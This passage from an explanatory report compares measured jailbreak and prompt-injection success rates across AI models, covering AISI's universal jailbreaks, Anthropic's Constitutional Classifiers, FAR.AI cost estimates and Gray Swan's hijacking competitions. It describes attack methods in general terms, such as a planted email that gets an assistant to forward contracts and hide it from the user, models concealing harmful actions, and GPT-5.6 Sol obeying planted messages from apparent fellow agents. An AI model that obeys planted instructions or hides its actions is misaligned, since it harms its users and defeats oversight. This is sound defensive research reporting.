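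Franco heads the security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which develops HackAgent, the attack software he used. He has an interest in showing that the software works, but the lab is independent of Anthropic.

### What the 97% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues reported a much higher jailbreak success rate, 97.14%, in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. They gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) written instructions to jailbreak nine other models, then left them to plan and hold the conversations unaided. Each attacker tried to get each target to answer 70 harmful requests, with ten messages per conversation.

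Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, and the researchers meant that score for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The attackers succeeded on 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%). But a request counted as a success if any attacker got even one reply that scored 5 from any target, and the attackers had 36 conversations, with 360 replies in total, for each request.

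The results for individual targets are more informative. At least one of the four attackers succeeded on 90% of the requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% against GPT-4o and 2.86%, or two requests, against Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are imprecise because there were only 70 requests. The study's preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet. It also reports that the judges agreed only moderately by one standard measure, though their scores were closely related by another.

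Results varied nearly as much between attackers as between targets. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 did so on 12.86%. Qwen3 often explained its tactics to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

The researchers ran two further experiments to find out what made the attacks work. When they sent the requests directly, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than 4.28% of them, so the conversations made a difference. They then tried ten of the requests with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, as the attacker, and only four of 900 replies received the top score. DeepSeek-R1 was built on the same underlying model as DeepSeek-V3, which supports the researchers' view that reasoning matters, but ten requests are a small sample.

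A simple defence looked promising. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had moved towards something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the reminder, and the researchers didn't measure how many legitimate requests it would block.

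Hagendorff and colleagues work at a university and a research institute and have no obvious commercial interest in the result. All their targets date from 2025 or earlier, so the 97% isn't a rate for current assistants. They also decline to compare it with rates from studies that judge success differently.

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

Developers can test a model before anyone else and can switch off its safeguards, but they also choose the tests and decide what to publish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request not refused counts as a successful attack, the success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

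The comparison probably favours Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the 91.5% may come from its cybersecurity section. Attack programs wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI acknowledges that those models' low scores are unsurprising. As in Anthropic's coding test, an attacker that had practised on Astra might succeed more often.

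To avoid a misleadingly good score, OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed set from an attack program that it hadn't used to produce training data. Astra's high refusal rates on the set are therefore unlikely to come only from memorising attacks from its training.

The system card also describes a harder test, in which attackers respond to the model's answers over several messages. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This result is stronger evidence of improvement than the results on fixed prompts, although OpenAI still ran and graded the test.

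Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test of the same kind. OpenAI called those results "directional rather than definitive", partly because a grader's mistake can make the model fail. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that never gives harmful help still has about a 40% chance of appearing to fail over 50 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

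OpenAI ran these multi-message tests without its full product safeguards, so they don't show how hard it is to jailbreak ChatGPT. Sol itself resisted jailbreaks no better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The stricter safeguards also interrupted honest users, so OpenAI let them retry their requests on a less capable model.

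The Astra card reports that the new model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, which suggests that it didn't get its better score simply by refusing more of everything.

### The results side by side

| Test | Attempts | Adaptive? | Product safeguards on? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang, single messages, 15 models | 2,006 prompts per model, one try each | No | No | 2.19% to 64.91% of prompts |
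| Conley and Chang, conversations, same models | About 466 attacks per model | Yes | No | 7.89% to 88.30% of attacks |
| Franco, simple disguises | Six per request | No | No | Opus 4.8: 0.17%; Fable 5: 0.04% of attempts |
| Franco, persuasion | One per request | No | No | Opus 4.8: 3.00%; Fable 5: 0.42%; Fable 5.1: 7.63% of requests |
| Franco, tree search | Up to 36 prompts per request | Yes | No | Opus 4.8: 8.52%; Fable 5: 5.02%; Fable 5.1: 8.75% of requests |
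| Hagendorff and colleagues, each of nine targets | Four conversations of ten messages per request | Yes | No | 2.86% to 90% of requests |
| Hagendorff and colleagues, all targets together | 36 conversations of ten messages per request | Yes | No | 97.14% of requests |
| OpenAI, cyber jailbreaks | Not stated | Probably not | Apparently not | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% of requests |

None of these tests covers a complete product with its filters, monitoring and account bans. The outside researchers accessed closed models through hosted services, which may have applied some filters, but the researchers didn't set out to test those filters.

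The tests show large differences between developers. In Cisco's conversations, attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against five Claude models, 12% to 25% against four OpenAI models, and 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, the only Google model tested. Hagendorff and colleagues also found an Anthropic model the hardest to jailbreak, using older models and a different method, so Anthropic's good results don't depend only on Cisco's choice of prompts. But knowing the developer doesn't replace testing the particular model, because success rates ranged from 8% to 31% across Amazon's three models, and turning on reasoning mode alone halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast.

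Franco's tests give the clearest comparison between a single attempt and a persistent attack, because he used the same requests and judges for both. Tree search succeeded about twelve times as often as one persuasive prompt against Fable 5 and nearly three times as often against Opus 4.8. The increase was only about a seventh against Fable 5.1, which was already vulnerable to persuasion. More than half of tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in the first of its three rounds, so an automated attacker gains a lot from a few revisions but less from each further round. These figures are weak evidence of what an expert could achieve with days to work on one model.

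Newer models don't consistently resist jailbreaks better than older ones in the same test. In Cisco's conversations, Amazon's jailbreak success rate fell from 28.87% with Nova Lite to 7.89% with Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's rate barely changed, from 23.50% with GPT-5.2 to 24.68% with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 did better on single prompts. The rate for Claude Opus rose from 11.16% with version 4.5 to 16.20% with version 4.6, though the rise may be partly chance. OpenAI's own adaptive tests found little change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then an improvement with Astra. Franco advises operators to test each new version themselves, because an upgrade can make an assistant easier to jailbreak on some requests and harder on others.

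## How hard is it to find a jailbreak that works on almost everything?

Most published jailbreak rates measure success on individual forbidden requests. But someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with a long series of steps, and a jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next. Suppose the job involves 50 questions, and tailoring a jailbreak to each takes five hours. The attacker then needs 250 hours, and every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice him and close his account. With a universal jailbreak, he spends the five hours once and uses the same jailbreak for all 50 questions.

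Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic study, that the danger is greatest when the attacker has no scientific training. A novice can't check whether a chemistry answer is correct, so he needs a reliable source that gives specific details and helps with nearly every step.

A jailbreak that gets full answers to most questions is still unlikely to get them for every step of a long process. In Anthropic's tests, the most successful attacker got full answers to six of ten questions. If each step has an independent 60% chance of a full answer, the chance of getting full answers for all the steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for a ten-step process and about 0.004% for a twenty-step one. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which also allows for partial answers, and describe it as illustrative. Real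 attackers would retry the steps that failed or look for the answers elsewhere. A trained chemist might lack only one detail, and would then need the jailbreak to work only once.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, searches for universal jailbreaks and reports them to developers. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said the team had broken every model it tried, but some had become much harder to break. One model took about ten minutes, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The talk is undated, but Davies describes the team's work on GPT-5, released in August 2025, as recent.

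Davies calls time a rough measure. The team jailbroke one model in ten minutes using a public attack it already knew, so that figure leaves out the time someone else spent inventing the attack. The increase still matters in practice because an attacker who could once have copied a jailbreak from the internet now needed most of a day's skilled work.

The time also depended on what the team asked for. With one model, it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other kinds of harmful content. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer's report of strong results for a new model can therefore be accurate even if people post easy jailbreaks of it online the same week.

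In a competition run by AISI and Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models, the more capable models resisted jailbreaks only a little better. Some people had expected resistance to improve simply as models became more intelligent. Davies, who compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, found that the differences were small next to the fortyfold rise from ten minutes to seven hours. He credits that rise to deliberate work by developers, such as extra training and separate filters. He has seen much less progress on models that anyone can download, because an attacker can alter the model itself and remove its protections.

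### What Anthropic's filters achieved

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented defense against jailbreaks. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, it might permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model then writes many example questions and answers of both kinds, and the developers train two filters on them. One filter checks the user's message, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

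Sharma and colleagues tested more than one version of these filters, and the results are easy to mix up. For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with a single jailbreak, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it far too strict to use in a product.

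One submission appeared to answer everything because a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

A later version of the filter, which covered chemical weapons, was practical to use. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing than the unfiltered model. In an automated test, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. However, the paid attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, which was too strict to use, and the later version was tested only automatically.

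In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) largely close this gap. They first found ways past the older design. Some attacks scattered a request across harmless-looking material, and others had the model disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would miss the meaning. The new design evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it.

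Running a language model as a filter over every conversation takes a lot of computing power, so the final version checks conversations in two stages. A simple formula called a linear probe first checks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. Only the conversations it flags as suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger filter.

| Filter design | High-risk flaws that paid attackers found | Universal jailbreaks among them | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
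|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with linear probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

An attack counts as a high-risk flaw if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one flaw, which took 30 hours to find.

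The clearest gain is that the new design needs less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that improvement. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, attackers would be expected to find about four flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

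No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Within hours on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI succeeded again in 2026, when its staff took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

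AISI tested GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

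AISI's testers had information that a criminal wouldn't get. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. A real attacker usually sees only that the answer has stopped, and has to guess which safeguard stopped it. Finding a jailbreak that works on almost everything would probably take longer without this information, though it's unclear by how much.

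These times don't show that progress stopped at seven hours, because AISI's methods improved over the period and cybersecurity may be harder to guard than biology. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gives a likely reason in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with him. Developers can tolerate restricting many harmless biology questions, as he found when Claude Fable 5 passed his question about fermenting sake to a less capable model. They can't restrict code as broadly, because malicious software looks much like ordinary systems software and programmers bring in much of their revenue.

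### The 83% in OpenAI's own test

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of graphics chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take the model hundreds of steps.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
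| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after fixes | 0% |

OpenAI had switched off the blocking that an attacker would have to get past, so the 83.0% is not the product's jailbreak rate. It shows that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. Before the fixes, the protected system failed against this attack 10.0% of the time.

OpenAI checked for lost ability because some jailbreaks make a model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that disguise the conversation, and Claude Opus 4's GPQA score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may receive bad advice. Gleave warns developers not to rely on this loss of ability, pointing to newer research that found almost none in leading models. The 0.6-point drop for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with that research.

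CyberGym is a demanding test for a jailbreak because the jailbreak has to keep working for the whole task. If a safeguard had an independent 1% chance of catching it at each step, about 13% of attempts would get through 200 steps undetected (0.99²⁰⁰). A jailbreak that gets one harmful answer in a chat might therefore fail during a long cyberattack.

The 0% is also the result for only one attack, after OpenAI had studied it and strengthened the system against it. AISI's testers were finding other jailbreaks for the same model.

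### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates. Most of the techniques came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The team combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500. The attacks were meant to get AI models to comply with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

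In tests from late June to mid-July 2026, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In a check against human labels, the automatic judges missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of failures as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

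The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average, equal to what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. The same calculation gives $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the $58 attack works in every domain, but according to the technical report, no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding a first one:

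cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

The estimate is based on a hypothetical attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the remaining combinations on about 100 requests and stops when one passes the 75% threshold. If the successful combinations closely resemble each other, the estimated effort goes up because the model has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

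| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Above $14,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Above $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Above $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Above $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak. If the attacks it tried had been good enough to produce three universal jailbreaks on average, a search would have found none only about 5% of the time. At that rate, a first success would cost $14,200. A larger search that also found nothing would have given a higher bound, so the true cost could be $15,000 or a million dollars, and there may be no universal jailbreak for this method to find.

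On these estimates, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 in four of the domains, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, the search found no difference between the four models. Gleave says all the developers built safeguards for biology first, which fits Davies's view that resistance comes from effort in a particular domain.

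The prices cover only the fees for using the models. They exclude the attacker's time, any accounts he loses, and the toolkit, which the calculation assumes he already has. Timm and colleagues therefore use the prices to compare models, not to estimate what a jailbreak would cost someone starting from nothing. Changing the assumptions altered the dollar figures but not the order of the models.

### Broken eventually, or a hundredfold harder?

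AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, often within hours, yet FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after its release. This may be partly because OpenAI was still fixing the system while AISI tested it, but the difference in attackers probably matters more. AISI's experts constantly revised their attacks and could see why each one failed, whereas FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, although they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

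The hundredfold difference therefore describes protection against someone who runs a ready-made toolkit and moves on if it fails. This protection is useful because many would-be attackers have no better method. The difference is a much weaker guide to how well a model would resist a patient expert. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models.

Gleave spent a decade working on such attacks and long believed that attackers would keep winning. He now thinks that defenders with the right technology have the advantage in one area, stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many messages. He argues that the model has to understand what the attacker wants and keep helping for thousands of tokens, which gives a monitor many chances to detect the misuse. Davies is more cautious. In his team's experience, each improvement in defence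 has led to more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

AISI's successes are evidence against any claim that the problem is solved, but the extra hours still help defenders, because a search that takes weeks leaves weeks of suspicious messages in the developer's records. The developer has to act on those messages, though, and banning accounts is a weak response at present because resellers sell replacements cheaply. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, so that attackers lose money with each banned account.

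A jailbreak also has to be found only once. If the person who finds it publishes it, anyone can use it until the developer learns of it and blocks it. A model that takes an expert three weeks to break but stays vulnerable for three months afterwards may be less safe than one that takes a day to break and an hour to fix.

An attacker who fails with Fable 5 can also try Grok 4.5, or download a model and remove its protections. FAR.AI tests every leading downloadable model and, according to Gleave, has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Strong safeguards on one company's model therefore prevent the most harm when that model can help with something dangerous that poorly protected models can't yet do.

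## How often can text hidden in documents and web pages take over an assistant?

An attacker who fails to jailbreak one company's model can try another's, but in a prompt injection he has to target whichever assistant the victim uses. However, he doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer has no account to ban. He can leave his text where an assistant will read it and doesn't need to be there when the attack happens.

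### From planted text to unwanted action

Suppose the shop's manager has an AI assistant that can read and send email for her. A stranger sends the shop what looks like a sales enquiry, but he has included a paragraph telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the shop's supplier contracts to an outside address.

The next morning the manager asks what came in overnight. The model can't open a mailbox, so it writes a tool call, and ordinary code fetches the emails and adds them to the model's input. That input now contains the shop's instructions, the manager's question and the stranger's paragraph, and the model generates its output from all of it. If the injection fails, the model just summarizes the emails. If it works, the model first writes a second tool call to send the contracts, which the code runs with the manager's permissions. The model then writes the summary she asked for,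 so she has no reason to suspect anything unless she looks in the sent folder.

The harm depends on what the assistant can read and do. If it could read private mail but not send or change anything, the stranger could spoil the manager's summary but not obtain the contracts. If it could send email but not read private data, he could make it send junk. If it could do both, he could make it send him the contracts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls injections especially dangerous when a model has this combination. It adds that attackers don't have to pick their victims, because text planted on a public web page can compromise any assistant that reads it.

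Some injections do harm without sending anything out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

### What 464 attackers found

That example comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered assistants that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

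The organisers gave the attackers more information than a criminal would normally have. Each attacker controlled only one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment, but could read the whole conversation leading up to it and knew exactly which action they had to make the assistant take. However, the assistant took only one turn, so attackers couldn't build up an attack over several.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

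Assistants took harmful actions more often than these rates suggest, because the rates count only cases that also met the concealment standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment standard in roughly half of those cases. Opus 4.5 met the standard in about 24% of the cases in which it took the action, so its 0.5% rate implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A shop would lose the money whether or not the assistant concealed the theft, but a concealed theft is likely to continue for longer.

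However, the competition's averages include many attempts by beginners, and experienced attackers often tried several drafts before submitting one. To see how well finished attacks worked, the organisers took 2,679 that had succeeded against at least one model and reran them on all 13 models, plus two others. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download.

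In these reruns, the 44 attacks in the set that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. An attack that gets past the best-defended model will therefore probably work on almost any other. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so attackers who practice on a free downloadable model may learn little about how to fool the best-defended assistants. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

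More capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack. The correlation between the models' scores on difficult science questions and their attack success rates was weak and could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The organisers think a developer's training methods matter more than the model's general ability.

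### Newer models on a harder set of attacks

Anthropic now reports results on a benchmark that developed out of the competition. It has 28 new scenarios, in which a successful attacker does something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. Contestants again supplied the attacks, and the final set contains 1,130 that transferred well between models, so it is harder than a random sample of contest entries. The list is fixed, however, so the attacks don't adapt to the model being tested.

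| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published these figures for its own and rival models in July 2026, and it has an obvious interest in the result because its models take the first four places. But the attacks came from an outside contest, and OpenAI has since published a worse figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0%, on a larger version of the same benchmark.

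With so few scenarios, small differences in the table mean little. If the rates are averages over the 28 scenarios, as they are in OpenAI's version, 2.0% equals about half a scenario. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is then less than a fifth of a scenario, while the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about five scenarios.

Eight months earlier, the best available result was an attack success rate of 33.6% within ten attempts, for Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic has since retired. The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The difference between 33.6% and 2.0% doesn't show how much the risk fell, because the attacks and scenarios were different.

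The measured success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 varied 16-fold across tests. With a single attempt, it was 4.7% on the retired benchmark, 0.5% in the competition and 2.5% when the organisers reran successful attacks. In a browser test by Anthropic, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts at each environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

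iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports newer figures from Gray Swan's risk tracker, launched in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to hijack in the competition, so a developer can go from last to first within a few releases.

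Some models that anyone can download did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A shop that runs one of these models on its own computers must provide most of the protection itself.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations and controls the findings, which makes its tracker more independent than a system card. But it also works for the developers it ranks, and Anthropic uses its attack software, so the tracker is not entirely separate from the industry.

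Even the best scores may not hold against other attacks. PromptArmor, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, built a benchmark around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. In *FrontierBreach*, the company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. It claims that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Carbon, which can't be quite right given Gray Swan's 2.5%.

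### OpenAI's scores for its own models

OpenAI mostly tests injections with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. TechRepublic reports that in the August 2026 results, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order is reversed in Anthropic's table, where Luna is by far the easiest of the three to hijack.

An operator choosing between Sol and Luna would pick a different model depending on whether they used OpenAI's figures or Anthropic's. OpenAI's figures are averages over single attempts, while Anthropic's are for 15 attempts, which could change which model ranks higher if each model's weaknesses are spread differently across the scenarios. The source of the attacks may matter more, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, and a model can become good at resisting one attacker's methods without becoming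 equally good at resisting people.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was clearly harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol in both kinds of test. OpenAI reports that the success rate of indirect attacks in its own tests fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, about an eighteenth of what it had been. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which OpenAI ran with 1,810 attacks, success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a little under a third of the earlier rate. The smaller improvement on attacks written by outsiders suggests that some of the improvement in OpenAI's own tests is specific to GPT-Red.

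Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI's version of the benchmark adds attacks from a later contest, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on it than on Anthropic's version. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without any. Sol was tested on both versions, so its results allow a rough comparison. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's version, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's, so Opus 5 was probably harder to hijack than Astra.

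Cheaper models in the same family may not share Astra's resistance. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a score that implies 2.87% of attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded. That is much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate than to Astra's, although the figure comes from a news site, not directly from OpenAI.

The alignment section of OpenAI's Astra system card describes a test in which models were given a browsing task on a simulated system that included a message board. Messages on the board appeared to come from other AI agents, and some urged the reader to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Among runs in which the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol did what the messages asked in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none.

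GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, but when planted instructions seemed to come from fellow agents, it followed them 52% of the time. OpenAI doesn't call the second case prompt injection, though the model was following text that someone had planted in material it read. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use. But it shows that a low success rate for injection attacks may hold only for the kinds of planted text that the testers thought of.

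### Attempts and scenarios in coding, desktop and browser tests

Anthropic also runs adaptive tests. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, made 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding test and in the desktop test, where the model operates a computer. In the browser test, professional attackers made ten attempts at each scenario.

The table shows results with the models' extended reasoning turned on. The safeguards in the first two tests were probes, which check incoming text for planted instructions. The browser test used all of auto mode as its safeguard.

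| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios hijacked at least once, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios hijacked at least once, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Desktop | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
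| Desktop | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, or about 45 out of 8,000, but those 45 were spread over almost a third of the scenarios. The success rate was more than 90% lower than against Opus 4.8, while the number of vulnerable scenarios fell by less than half. Opus 5 is therefore much harder to attack in a single attempt, although an attacker with 200 attempts would still succeed in many of the same scenarios.

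Few real attackers get 200 attempts at a scenario they can study in advance. Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because a criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up its assistant, and each failed attempt makes the criminal easier to detect. Anthropic has let outsiders attack its live models for rewards, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the results.

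The desktop test gives the best evidence of progress over time. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that attackers had hijacked Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14. If all three models faced the same scenarios, the number vulnerable without safeguards fell from 11 with Opus 4.6 to seven with Opus 4.8 and one with Opus 5 within about six months.

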